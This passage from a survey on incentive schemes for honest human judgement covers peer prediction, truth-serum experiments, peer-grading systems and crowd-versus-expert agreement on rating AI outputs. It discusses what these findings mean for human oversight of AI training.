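In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) instead showed nearly 2,000 Mechanical Turk workers exactly how the payment worked, and made no promise that honesty would pay. The workers played a game about children collecting sweets at Halloween from a house that is equally likely to be one of two types. The sweets are M&M's and gummy bears, with 20% M&M's at one type of house and 70% at the other. Each player secretly receives one sweet and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown sets each player's payment by comparing the players' reports, and the instructions made clear that players could claim either kind.

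Under the first payment rule, two players who both said "M&M's" earned $1.50 each, and two who both said "gummy bears" earned $1.20 each. If they disagreed, the one who said "M&M's" earned $0.10 and the other earned $0.30. Honesty is an equilibrium under this rule because players expect to earn more by being honest when the others are honest. A player holding M&M's can then expect 92 cents for honesty and 67 cents for lying, and a player holding gummy bears can expect 90 cents and 57 cents. But if everyone always says "M&M's", everyone earns $1.50 per round.

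Groups of three or four played together for 20 or 30 rounds and could see a summary of earlier reports. The researchers tried four payment rules, each in just over 100 games:

| Players | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all always give the same answer | Games that ended in an uninformative equilibrium | Games that ended with everyone honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46% on "M&M's" | 5% or fewer |
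| 3 | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on "gummy bears" | Under 4% |
| 4 | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5% on a fixed three-to-one split | None |
| 4 | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% on "M&M's" | None |

The second rule paid the same for either answer, which should have made it harder for players to settle on one, but they still did, helped by gummy bears being slightly more common. The last two rules discouraged players from all giving the same answer. This prevented most of the coordination but did not make groups honest. Under the third rule, more than half of the players chose almost at random. Under the fourth, a quarter were answering "M&M's" every time by the end, although everyone being honest would have paid more than three times as much as everyone giving the same answer.

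Another 411 people played alone for a fixed 90 cents a round. Two thirds of them told the truth in every round, even though lying would not have lowered their pay.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Players in the game had ample opportunity to learn how to exploit the payments, because they saw the payment table, played with the same partners repeatedly, and could adjust to what those partners did. The workers in the 2011 experiment received a description that encouraged them to be honest.

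Honest reporting also took no effort in the game, because the sweet was shown on the screen, so paying people to read carefully could not help. Lehmann thinks this strongly favoured the fixed payment, and Gao, Mao and colleagues agree that peer payments may do better when honest work takes much more effort than strategic behaviour. The people on fixed pay also played alone and saw nobody else's reports, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the payment rule.

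People who rate AI outputs for a living resemble both groups. Reading a long answer takes effort, so an incentive scheme has room to improve their work. But they may work under the same rule for months, and they can learn its weaknesses from each other. While running the game, Gao, Mao and colleagues monitored several forums where Mechanical Turk workers discuss tasks, and answered questions there to stop people from giving away the details.

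### Catching people who recognise things that do not exist

Most tests of the truth serum concern opinions or private behaviour, so researchers have no correct answers to check responses against. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, avoided this problem by asking people which names and terms on a list they recognised. A third of the items were invented, so anyone who claimed to recognise one of these was lying, careless or mistaken.

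In the first experiment, 133 people judged 72 items. Those in the truth serum groups learned that an MIT professor had invented a scoring method that rewards honesty, and that the top third of scorers would each receive $25. In the other groups, a random third received $25. Some people in each condition could also earn 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. The second experiment, with 117 students and 60 items, raised this bonus to 25 cents and showed people their payment after each answer. The table gives the share of invented items that people claimed to recognise:

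| | Without the truth serum | With the truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no bonus for claiming | 20% | 14% |
| First experiment, 10 cents per claimed item | 42% | 14% |
| Second experiment, no bonus for claiming | 24% | 13% |
| Second experiment, 25 cents per claimed item | 55% | 16% |

The truth serum almost cancelled the temptation to exaggerate. When there was no bonus, it had little effect on how often people claimed to recognise real items. The rate went from 58% to 57% in the first experiment and from 58% to 54% in the second. A few items changed more, including Vicente Fox, a former president of Mexico, whose claimed recognition fell by 19 percentage points. Some people had presumably been bluffing about him, but others may have become too cautious to say they knew the name.

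Both experiments included the promise that honesty pays. To test the payments alone, Weaver and Prelec gave 27 people the same list without explaining the scoring or asking them to be honest, and showed them only what they earned for each answer. They claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on, so they seem to have learned from the payments. Overall, they claimed 19% of the invented items, compared with 24% for people on flat pay and 13% for people given both the payments and the promise. This is the best evidence that the formula itself can change behaviour, but the group was very small.

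The payments in that test were also fixed in advance, using scores from the previous experiment, so participants could not make a false answer profitable by persuading others to give it too, as the players in the Halloween game did. The formula can reward exaggeration once enough people exaggerate. Weaver and Prelec calculated the scores that each group's answers in the first experiment would have produced. In the group with a bonus for claiming items and no truth serum, claiming an invented item would have scored 0.23 on average, compared with 0.08 for admitting ignorance.

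### Simply telling people that honesty pays

The promise that honesty will pay has stronger evidence than any of the scoring formulas. Frank and colleagues tested it in 2017 in large online experiments, which Lehmann describes. They asked people to toss coins and roll dice and report the results, and paid extra for heads and high numbers. Nobody could check an individual toss, but a fair coin lands heads half the time, so too many heads would reveal lying in the group. The promise reduced over-reporting of the better-paid results, while showing people their scores after each report added little. The formula gives people no reason to be honest here, because one person's coin toss doesn't help predict another's.

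People also tend to overstate their generosity. In another experiment by Weaver and Prelec, which Lehmann summarises, people who had to hand over real money donated 44% of their earnings, while people who were only asked what they would give said 77%, or 47% with the promise. In 2010, Barrage and Lee found that the promise had a weaker effect when students voted on donating to a public good. Real donations won 40% of the votes, while hypothetical ones won 81% without the promise and 66% with it. Warning students about the tendency to exaggerate worked just as well as the promise, which affected only women and people with little experience of such studies.

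The promise made no difference when Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022) asked people about their health, well-being and knowledge of languages, perhaps because few people had a reason to lie. But when the researchers preselected an answer, people who had received the promise were slightly less likely to leave it selected.

Gao, Mao and colleagues mention a survey by John, Loewenstein and Prelec that asked psychologists about questionable research practices. Psychologists surveyed using the Bayesian truth serum admitted to more of these practices than a control group did. Nobody knew what the psychologists had actually done, so the higher rate shows more honesty only if people rarely confess to things they haven't done.

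Lehmann concludes that the promise improves accuracy slightly but reliably. He also warns that it may deceive people, because under the truth serum honesty pays best only if others are honest and several other assumptions hold, which no researcher can guarantee in advance. He cites an experiment in which honest people did not earn the most. Raters who work under the same scheme every day would have many chances to notice when honesty doesn't pay best, and might then stop believing other instructions too.

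### Whether explaining the rule helps

Explaining the payment to people does not guarantee honest reports. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tested the binarized scoring rule, which economists widely use to ask people for probabilities. The rule rewards accuracy with a better chance of winning a fixed prize instead of with more money, so honesty is best even for people who dislike risk. The researchers asked participants for a probability they had already been given, so every false report could be identified. When participants had clear information about the incentives, they gave false reports more than 40% of the time, and only 15% of them consistently told the truth.

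The false reports were conservative, meaning they understated how far the odds favoured one outcome. The rule's payoffs may make this tempting. In the standard version, a person who gives probability *q* to an event wins the prize with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)² if it happens and 1 − *q*² if it doesn't. Suppose the true probability is 70%. An honest report gives a 91% chance of the prize if the event happens and 51% if it doesn't, or 79% on average. A report of 50% gives a 75% chance either way. Someone who sees these figures may prefer the 75% because it seems safer, even though an honest report gives a better chance overall.

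This rule has a much simpler guarantee than any peer payment, because other people's behavior cannot affect which report is best. Explaining a peer payment involves explaining why a rater's own opinion is evidence about other people's opinions, and why it matters whether those people are honest. Lehmann quotes a description of most peer payment rules as "extraordinarily difficult to fathom" and notes that the rules with the strongest theoretical guarantees tend to be the most complicated.

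The added complexity may not provide much protection. In *Simulation-Based Approaches for Evaluating Information Elicitation Mechanisms and Information Aggregation Algorithms*, Burrell (2023) used simulated students and real course grades to test how well various peer payment rules resist strategic reports. The strength of a rule's theoretical guarantee only roughly predicted how well it resisted them.

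Raters may need only a simple account of how an incentive scheme works. Karger and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 1,284 people recruited through Prolific, who each made ten forecasts. One group received flat pay and another was paid for accuracy. A third was told that they would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with an excellent forecasting record. The last two groups were both significantly more accurate than the flat-pay group and did not differ significantly from each other. As Lehmann points out, the superforecasters were a separate group whose own pay depended on the actual outcomes. The people predicting them were in effect being checked against a trusted source, and had no opportunity to agree on an uninformative answer.

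Two other teams told participants the basic features of the peer truth serum, which pays for agreement and pays more when the shared answer is rare. Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca used it for peer grading in a real class in 2016, and Timko and colleagues used it in 2023 to collect self-reports from online workers. Both found small but significant improvements in data quality. The researchers checked comprehension, but Lehmann doubts whether participants understood the rule itself. In their 2016 paper on trusted checks, Gao and colleagues wrote that an earlier experiment by Faltings and colleagues also found truthful reporting, but they called the experimental record mixed.

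Lehmann considers the evidence for all these rules too weak to recommend them for science, policy or business. In the most successful tests, researchers either told people that honest answers would earn them more or compared them with a group that already had a reason to be accurate. The Halloween game did neither, and its players could also adjust to one another's reports from round to round.

### Raters who ask a language model

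All these experiments depend on raters making their own judgements. An online rater can now paste an answer into a chatbot and submit its verdict, and the usual incentives do little to prevent this.

Suppose a language model judges the batch of 100 AI answers, 70 of them correct, with 80% accuracy, the same as a rater who reads them. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, a rater who submits the model's verdicts while everyone else reads earns 0.151 per item, the same as they would earn by reading. Two raters who both submit the model's verdicts always agree on the shared item and agree 52.9% of the time on different items, so each earns 0.471 per item.

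Using the model is a more serious temptation than judging by length. The first rater to judge by length earns nothing as long as everyone else reads, but the first to use the model earns as much as by reading, without the effort. Each additional rater who uses it then makes it more profitable for the rest. Gold questions don't help, because the model answers them as accurately as an honest reader would.

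Raters who accept a model's verdicts can make the majority less accurate even if the model is as accurate as a person, because everyone who relies on the same model makes the same mistakes. If 101 raters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 98% of the time. If 20 of them instead submit the verdicts of one model that is also right 60% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to about 73%. If 41 do so, it falls to 60%, because the other raters almost never outvote them when the model is wrong.

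A much better model can also make the crowd's majority verdict less accurate. Suppose the 41 raters use a model that is right 90% of the time. The average accuracy of individual reports rises from 60% to 72%, but the majority of the 101 raters now agrees with the model nearly every time, so it is right only 90% of the time instead of 98%.

To look for copied verdicts without knowing which answers are correct, an evaluator can first run the items through the model and group them by whether it approves or rejects them. The evaluator then applies Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule within each group, so the shared item and the two comparison items all have the same verdict from the model. Raters who copied the model give every item in a group the same verdict, so their agreement on the shared item earns them nothing. Two raters who read the answers still earn an average of 0.103, because they sometimes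 notice the same mistakes by the model.

This check works only if the evaluator correctly guesses which model the raters are using. Two raters who both used a different model would still agree on its particular mistakes and be paid for it. The check also leaves honest raters with about two thirds of what the original rule would have paid them, or less if they happen to share many of the model's errors.

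### Effort and competence

There is some direct evidence that incentives make people work harder. In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, people under the truth serum spent 14% longer on the questionnaire. In Karger and colleagues' forecasting experiment, people who had to predict the superforecasters' forecasts spent as much time and consulted as many sources as people whose pay depended on the outcomes.

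But most of the tasks required little skill. Players in the Halloween game had just seen their sweet, and people usually know whether they recognise a name. The payment only had to give them a reason to report what they already knew. By contrast, a rater judging a difficult proof may be honest and careful and still have no idea whether it is correct.

In 2020, Mandal and colleagues tested several versions of a peer payment on Mechanical Turk workers who were making forecasts. Lehmann reports that accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups and that the average error in every group was worse than random guessing. Lee and colleagues promised people rewards for honesty when asking them to predict American football games. Even those who considered themselves extremely knowledgeable did slightly worse than media experts.

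Some of the invented items on Weaver and Prelec's list were easy to mistake for real ones. Even with the truth serum, 54% of people claimed to recognise "interjunction", which resembles the grammatical term "interjection", and 43% claimed to know a third *Sister Act* film that was never made. The rates were almost the same without the truth serum. Weaver and Prelec think many of these people sincerely believed the items were real, in which case a payment for honesty gave them no reason to change their answers.

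## Field evidence: students grading one another

Competence is less of a problem in peer grading than it was for the paid forecasters, because students have usually done the assignment themselves. But courses last for months, so students have time to learn how the grading works and take advantage of it.

### How a peer-graded course runs

The instructor first writes a rubric, which splits the grade into components. *Better Peer Grading through Bayesian Inference*, by Zarkoob, d'Eon and colleagues, describes four runs of an undergraduate course on the social effects of computing at the University of British Columbia between 2018 and 2021. Students gave each essay between 0 and 5 points for structure, evidence, subject matter and English. They trained on calibration essays, whose grades the whole staff had agreed on. Each new essay then went to four or five students, and software combined their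 grades. Coursera and edX, two large online course platforms, take the median grade, according to *Removing Bias and Incentivizing Precision in Peer-grading* (Chakraborty, Jindal and Nath, 2024).

Students who think their grade is too low can usually appeal and have a staff member regrade the work. Appeals don't correct grades that are too high, since students have no reason to contest them. *Ensuring Honest Effort in Peer Grading* (Chakraborty, Jindal and Nath, 2018) mentions studies in which students under poorly designed schemes consistently gave higher grades than an instructor would. If most of an essay's graders are generous, the median grade will be too high, and the appeals process won't catch the error.

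Mechanical TA, a system that Wright and colleagues proposed and Zarkoob and colleagues later refined, uses teaching assistants to keep peer grading reliable. Students start with calibration essays and grade under supervision. Those who prove reliable then grade on their own, though assistants still check some of their work at random. In the British Columbia course, the assistants mostly chose what to check by looking for warning signs, such as suspiciously high grades, disagreement between graders, or a grader with a poor record.

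These checks still required staff to grade more than a third of the essays. About 120 students wrote 11 essays each, roughly 1,300 per run, and the assistants graded between 474 and 644 of them.

### Working out the true grade

In 2013 Piech and colleagues published an influential analysis of more than 63,000 peer grades from Coursera. The simplest of their main models, PG1, assumes that

reported grade = true grade + grader's bias + random error.

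A grader with a positive bias is generous. Graders also differ in the variance of their random error, and a grader's reliability is 1 divided by that variance. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, report that Piech and colleagues' models estimated true grades better than the method Coursera used at the time, and that correcting for bias was the largest single reason.

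Software can estimate a grader's bias without knowing any true grades. If Dan consistently grades essays a point lower than the other graders do, he is probably harsh, and the software can add about a point to his grades. But like the Dawid-Skene method, the software cannot detect an error that the whole crowd shares, such as grading too generously, without staff grades or other outside information.

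PG1 also assumes that students read what they grade. Suppose the class average is 4 and Eve gives every essay a 4 without opening it. Most essays deserve close to a 4, so she looks like an excellent grader. Zarkoob and colleagues therefore add a probability that a student makes an effort on any given essay. In their model, a student who makes no effort usually reports a grade near the class average and occasionally a random one.

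An invented example shows how the model can detect that Eve skips the reading. Suppose that students skip it 20% of the time, and give a 4 in 90% of those cases. When they do read, they give a 4 to 80% of the essays that deserve one, but to only 5% of those that deserve a 2. If Eve gives a 4 to an essay that clearly deserves a 2, the probability that she didn't read it is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.04), or 82%. If the essay deserves a 4, the probability is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.64), or 22%, barely above the initial 20%. Detecting laziness takes time because only unusual essays provide much evidence of it.

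The model's other addition accounts for rounding. Two careful graders who both think an essay is worth about 3.5 may report 3 and 4, which looks like a serious disagreement. The model treats each report as a rounded version of a more precise opinion, so it predicts more disagreement about this essay than about one worth exactly 3.

The software estimates every grade, bias, reliability and effort level together, starting with random guesses. It then redraws each guess in turn, according to how probable each value is given the current guesses for the rest. After thousands of rounds, the spread of the guesses shows how uncertain each quantity is. Staff can use that uncertainty to decide which essays to check and which students need more practice.

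### What the classroom data can and cannot confirm

Zarkoob and colleagues tested the model on 6,088 to 7,068 peer grades from each run of the course by hiding a tenth of the grades at a time and predicting them from the rest. The predictions got significantly worse in all four runs when they removed the model's treatment of rounding, but in only one when they removed effort. The staff had worked harder to catch lazy grading in two of the other runs, so those runs probably had less of it. Either change moved final grades by only 0.05 to 0.15 points on average. Allowing for a link between how well students write and how reliably they grade didn't improve the predictions.

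A model can predict the grade another student will give without finding the right grade, which was unknown for most of these essays. Zarkoob and colleagues therefore measured accuracy in simulated classes of 120 students, in which teaching assistants graded a quarter of the work. The model's estimates were off by an average of 0.52 points when one student graded each essay, 0.41 with four students, and less than 0.2 with 32. A single typical teaching assistant was off by 0.48.

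This is encouraging, but the simulated students' biases and random errors were independent from student to student, so adding graders was bound to help. The simulation did not include shared errors, such as a misconception that half the class picked up in the same lecture.

More weeks of data greatly improved the model's estimates of graders' reliability and effort but hardly improved the grades. Between the first week and about the eighth, the correlation between students' estimated and actual rank rose from 0.6 to about 0.9 for reliability and from 0.3 to about 0.7 for effort. Most of the remaining error in the grades came from having only four graders per essay. The estimates of effort became much worse when the model assumed the wrong spread of grades from students who made no effort.

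The staff based each student's mark for grading on an optimistic estimate of the student's reliability, but assigned extra practice based on a pessimistic one. They also had to make the final grades acceptable to students, who consider a grade unfair if it falls outside the range their graders gave. Zarkoob and colleagues solved this by expressing each grade as a rounded weighted average of the graders' reports, which would have changed 6.5% of grades.

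### Students with a reason to mark each other down

Some students read their classmates' work carefully and then grade it dishonestly. In a survey at a technical institute in India, 49% of 549 students expected their classmates to grade harshly to improve their own rank. Chakraborty and colleagues designed a mechanism called PEQA (Peer Evaluation with Quality Assurance) for students who grade this way.

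Half the papers each student receives are probes, which staff have already graded. Students know this but can't tell which papers are probes. The mechanism estimates each student's bias by averaging the difference between the student's grades and the staff's on the probes, then subtracts that bias from the student's other grades. If Dan gives a 6 and a 4 to probes that staff graded 8 and 6, the mechanism adds 2 to his other grades, so he gains nothing by being uniformly harsh.

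The final grade of any other paper is a weighted average of the corrected reports. Each report's weight is inversely proportional to the spread of that student's errors on the probes. Suppose two corrected reports are 7 and 5, and the second student's errors are twice as spread out. The grade is then (7 × 1 + 5 × 0.5)/1.5, or about 6.3. The full formula also includes the expected class average as if it were another report. Students also earn a bonus based on how much closer their reports bring the final grade to the true one. If nobody appeals, the mechanism treats its own grade as the true one.

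Many students can grade the same probes, so staff don't have to grade more papers as the class grows. To keep students from recognising reused probes, Chakraborty and colleagues suggest adding artificial papers with known mistakes, which are easy to produce.

The researchers tested PEQA with 42 students in a programming course, and the ordinary median with another 27. In three rounds, each student graded parts of five classmates' quizzes. Students in the top quarter of the class received 650 rupees, and those in the other quarters received 450, 250 and 50. The ethics committee had not allowed the researchers to use real course grades as the reward. The instructor also graded every quiz.

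In the first two rounds, the students' grades were on average very close to the instructor's. In the third and final round, their grades were lower by about 16% of the available marks under both schemes. Perhaps the students were retaliating against harsh grading, or realized that nobody could retaliate after the last round. PEQA did not make them more honest, and its theory gives no reason to expect that it would, because a constant bias neither helps nor hurts the student doing the grading.

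PEQA did produce better grades. In the last round, it misgraded only one of 42 quizzes, by half a point, while the median misgraded 4 of 27, always too low. When the researchers reanalysed the median group's reports and subtracted each student's estimated bias, the average error disappeared for that group too. The bias correction therefore seems to explain the whole improvement, with no need for the bonus or the weights. The test was small, though, and students worked in a supervised lab, grading programming questions with clear right answers.

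### Whether peer payments identify the best graders

Most theory of peer payments concerns what raters earn on average, but students care about the grade they actually get. Burrell and Schoenebeck point out that an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not the same as a B. They therefore ask whether the payments rank students by the quality of their grading, a property they call measurement integrity.

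The researchers first simulated classes of 500 honest students, each grading four papers per assignment on a scale from 0 to 10. The students differed in bias and effort. For each payment rule, the researchers compared the students' total payments with the squared errors in their grades. They repeated the comparison with real grades from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University, which had 49 to 94 students each semester.

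One of the best rules simply scores students by how close their grades are to each paper's average grade. Even output agreement did better than most of the more sophisticated rules, including correlated agreement. The sophisticated rules have to estimate how different students' grades are related, and one course has too little data to do this well. Two mutual-information rules did much better when Burrell and Schoenebeck used PG1 to estimate those relationships.

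The real data showed a similar but much less clear pattern. The "true" grades in that data came partly from an algorithm that used the students' own reports. This may have favoured rules that reward students for staying close to the consensus.

The simple rule is easy to exploit. Suppose Eve thinks a paper deserves a 9 and the class average is 7. An unusually high impression is often partly a mistake, so reporting an 8 will usually bring her closer to the other graders. Burrell and Schoenebeck simulated this strategy, which they call hedging, and several others in classes of 100. They varied the number of dishonest students from 10 to 90, then switched one honest student to the same strategy and recorded the change in that student's rank. Hedging reliably improved the student's rank under the simple rule.

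One of the PG1-based rules almost never rewarded any of these strategies. Under this rule, agreeing on an unusual 9 earns more than agreeing on a more common 7. It was worse than the simple rule at ranking honest students, but better than most of the other rules.

The researchers simulated all the dishonesty in this study, and only in forms they had chosen. They left out signals that students can read at a glance, such as typing errors or the quality of the introduction. We therefore can't tell from the results whether the rule would still work if a class had settled on grading by appearance.

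### Scoring written reviews with language models

Students learn little from a numerical grade on an essay, so many courses also ask their peers for written comments, and someone then has to judge those comments. A language model can quickly compare a student's review with the instructor's, but Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* that students may score higher by inventing criticisms.

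Wu and Hartline (2024), in *ElicitationGPT*, give the model a narrower task. It first reads the instructor's reviews of several submissions to the same assignment and lists the points they make, such as "the induction step skips a case". For each point, it then decides whether the instructor's review of a particular submission agrees, disagrees or doesn't mention it, and does the same for the student's review. A proper scoring rule compares the two sets of answers. If 20% of submissions skip a case, one of the rules they consider gives these scores:

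| The student's review | The case is missing | The case is not missing |
|---|---|---|
| Says it is missing | 1 | 0.375 |
| Says it is not missing | 0 | 0.625 |
| Does not mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Students gain nothing by inventing criticisms, provided that the model interprets both reviews correctly. A student who claims that the case is missing without having read the submission has an expected score of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5, the same as for saying nothing. A student who has read it and knows the answer has an expected score of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.7.

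The method's ranking of a set of reviews from a peer-graded course was close to the instructor's, and closer than the rankings from scoring rules that used the students' numerical grades. Its scores also matched students' overall course grades more closely than the instructor's review scores did. Wu and Hartline say the method may judge reviews more reliably than the instructor. But overall grades include exams and homework, so they are only a rough guide to how well someone reviews.

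There are many proper scoring rules, and they can rank reviews differently. Lu and colleagues select the one whose scores come closest to the instructor's, scoring each point separately so that important ones can count for more. This rule predicted the instructor's scores better than ElicitationGPT did. The same procedure can start from the scores a language model gives when asked directly, and produce a similar rule that doesn't reward making things up. In both cases, an instructor has to review the submission first.

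### From the classroom to AI oversight

Correcting for bias works in a classroom because students' grades depend on the quality of the work, however harsh the students are. This may not be true of raters who cannot follow what they are judging. Suppose a rater gives every proof 8 out of 10, and the probes' correct grades average 6. The estimated bias is 2, so every corrected grade is 6. The average is now right, but sound and unsound proofs still get the same grade.

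All these systems also rely on staff who know the right answer, which an evaluator of AI outputs has only for work that somebody can check. PEQA assumes that graders have the same bias on probes as on everything else. This is plausible for two answers to the same quiz question, but much less so when the probes are school-level problems and the other items are research-level proofs.

Students may learn what their classmates like, but they write only a dozen or so essays in a course, so they have little chance to adapt to their graders. Training a model on ratings shifts its outputs toward errors that raters miss, so a measurement of rater bias made before training can soon be out of date. Appeals would not solve this, because they reveal grades that are too low, and the dangerous errors in training are grades that are too high.

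The stakes in a classroom are also modest. Moving up a quarter of the class in the PEQA experiment was worth 200 rupees, and even that may have been enough to make students mark each other down. An AI company has far more to gain from good ratings. PEQA could correct for the students' harshness because they were roughly equally harsh on every paper. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that students might instead mark down only the good papers, and suggest measuring bias separately on good and bad probes. But a rater who wants to promote one company's model could rate all the others honestly, and only probes from that model would reveal the bias.

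## Experiments: non-expert judgements of AI outputs compared with experts and known answers

Instructors can measure a student grader's bias because they know what grade the work deserves. Researchers who ask ordinary people to rate AI outputs often don't know the right verdict, so they report how closely the raters agree with one another or with experts. These agreement scores are easy to misread.

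### What an agreement score measures

Raters agree partly by accident. In the batch with 70 correct answers, two independent raters who are each right 80% of the time match on 68% of the answers, but they would match 52.9% of the time even on unrelated ones. Cohen's kappa subtracts this accidental agreement and divides by the most that could be left:

κ = (0.68 − 0.529)/(1 − 0.529) = 0.32.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha is similar but works with any number of raters. It is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. When raters use a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which squares the gap between two ratings so that large disagreements count for more.

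The numerator of kappa is the average payment under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, so kappa has the same weaknesses. It shrinks when nearly all the answers are correct. With 90 correct answers instead of 70, kappa for the same two raters is only 0.17. If both raters judge by length alone, kappa is 1, the maximum.

A crowd can also be useful when its raters have a low agreement score with each other. Each of these raters has a kappa of 0.56 with an expert who is always right, but the majority verdict of eleven such raters has a kappa of 0.97. Voting removes most of their independent errors. It would not remove errors that the raters shared, and those errors would raise the agreement score between raters.

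### Generous raters

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared crowds with experts on 200 text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. People wrote all the replies, so the study does not test judgements of AI outputs, but the researchers want to use such ratings to check chatbots that comfort people. The experts were three of the researchers, including two senior professors of communication. They and the crowd answered the same 21 questions, such as how far the supporter dismissed the other person's emotions.

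The median weighted kappa among the experts was 0.58. The paper gives the median between the crowd and the experts as 0.33 in one place and 0.20 in another, and the 21 values it lists support 0.33. Only one question had crowd-expert agreement as high as the agreement among experts.

To see how much a larger crowd would help, we can write weighted kappa as

κ = 2*C*/(*V*₁ + *V*₂ + *d*²),

where *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the variances of the experts' and the crowd's ratings, *C* is their covariance and *d* is the gap between their averages. Random error increases *V*₂, and averaging more raters reduces it. A general tendency to rate too high increases *d*, which stays the same however many raters there are.

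Suppose the experts' ratings have a variance of 1, and each crowd worker reports the experts' rating plus one point, plus an independent error with a variance of 2. The crowd's kappa with the experts would be:

| Workers averaged | Ratings as reported | After subtracting the extra point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.99 |

Correcting for the three original workers' overly high ratings helps more than hiring 97 more workers. But the evaluator needs some expert ratings to know how much to subtract from theirs.

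In Kumar and colleagues' study, the crowd gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. The researchers suggest that laypeople give a supporter credit for good intentions, while experts judge the words. The crowd also made more specific errors that subtracting a point from everyone's ratings wouldn't correct. In one conversation the supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive. One crowd worker agreed with them, but others thought the reply validated the person's emotions, showed understanding or encouraged the person to say more.

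Kumar and colleagues conclude that averaging does not close the gap between crowds and experts. Their evidence is weak because the crowds were tiny. One dataset had a single rating per conversation, another had two, a third had two to four, and the fourth had a median of three. A larger crowd would probably have agreed better with the experts, though its ratings would still have been too high. Workers on the single-rating dataset had up to an hour of training, with feedback, and still fell short of the experts.

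It is also debatable whether the experts were right. In one dataset, the people who received the replies also rated them. On six questions, their ratings had a median kappa of 0.33 with the crowd's and only 0.11 with the experts'. Kumar and colleagues warn that both groups may have been too polite. But if the purpose of a reply is to make someone feel understood, the recipient's opinion seems at least as relevant as an expert's.

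### Raters who compare AI answers

In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) had people judge AI outputs. In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a language model searches for documents and writes an answer based on them. For each of 65 topics, the researchers collected three answers from the language model GPT-4o and three from people. They recruited 420 workers to compare the answers in pairs on seven questions, such as which was easier to follow and which covered more aspects of the topic. Five workers judged each pair.

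Workers earned a flat $5.50 for a questionnaire of 15 pairs, which took 25 minutes on average, or 100 seconds per pair. The researchers rejected anyone who took under ten minutes. They considered 120 words in 20 seconds a fast reading pace. At that pace, reading two answers of 270 words each takes 90 seconds and leaves ten seconds for seven questions, so many workers must have skimmed.

Alpha averaged only 0.19 across the seven questions. The researchers then estimated each worker's competence with MACE, a method similar in purpose to Dawid-Skene, and removed roughly the worst quarter of the workers, which raised alpha to 0.41. It reached 0.48 when they also left out the fifth of the pairs on which workers disagreed most, and the researchers judged the results reliable.

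Like Dawid-Skene, MACE estimates workers' reliability from how their answers relate to everyone else's, so the workers it rated lowest may have been careless or may have been the few who saw a problem.

An expert check could have told these cases apart, but the researchers ran one only on 30 pairs that the crowd had found hard to decide. Three of them judged these pairs and also failed to agree (average alpha 0.03). The three chose "neutral" more often than the workers, who tended to avoid it. Many of these pairs probably had no better answer, in which case neither experts nor more workers could have found one. The check did not cover the pairs on which the crowd agreed, where a shared error would be.

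Gienapp and colleagues also didn't ask the workers to judge whether the answers were true, because checking that requires comparing each answer closely with its sources. Workers preferred GPT-4o's answers to the human ones on all seven questions, and they preferred bulleted lists to essays. They gave GPT-4o's answers an average grade of 4.1 out of 6, compared with 3.0 for the human answers. These preferences may be sound, but a model could satisfy them with invented facts.

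Having workers compare answers in pairs clearly reduced noise. When Gienapp and colleagues asked workers to rate answers one at a time instead, alpha was only 0.21, even after the correction for competence. People seem to find it easier to say which of two answers is more detailed than to decide whether one is "somewhat" or "very" detailed.

Pooling would have helped more in Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues' *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants help people keep control of their own decisions. For example, it checks whether an assistant corrects a user's false belief or refuses to make an important life decision for them. In the study, 468 people assessed 900 AI responses, with an average of 5.2 assessments per response. Agreement was 0.32 between one person and the average of the others, and 0.58 between the language model o3 and the human average.

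The comparison shows that o3 was closer to the crowd's average than a typical member was. It doesn't show that o3 judged better than the crowd, because an average is less noisy than an individual. If the 0.32 reflects independent noise around a shared opinion, two groups of five people would agree at about 0.6, and two groups of twenty at about 0.85. By this rough calculation, o3 was about as close to the crowd as a second crowd of five would have been.

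More people would therefore give a more stable answer, but we can't tell whether it would be a better one, because Sturgeon and colleagues did not compare the crowd with specialists. They say that crowd workers are not a source of ground truth, and in the disagreements between people and models that they examined, they tended to side with the models. They think the workers may have lacked knowledge or time, but they also acknowledge that some of the questions involve values. Even a careful reader who thinks an AI companion is good for a lonely user will disagree with a rule that penalises the assistant for accepting that role.

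### Disagreement caused by the question

Raters can also disagree because the instructions are unclear. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, studied this with political texts, such as speeches and newspaper paragraphs, from 14 published studies. The three, all doctoral students in political science, classified 100 texts from each study without discussing them or training for the task. Thirteen language models did the same. The researchers then randomly assigned 165 crowd workers to 15 versions of the tasks (the original 14 and a revision of one), with about 11 workers per version. Each worker classified 20 texts, half chosen because the models agreed most about them and half because the models agreed least.

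The students' average alpha was 0.61 in the seven tasks on which they agreed best and 0.28 in the other seven. All but the oldest model agreed with the students at similar rates, while the crowd agreed with them less in both groups of tasks. The researchers had expected the crowd's lower agreement because crowd workers have less incentive to pay attention. But the crowd workers also disagreed more on the texts that the students and the models disagreed about, which they would have no reason to do if carelessness were the only problem.

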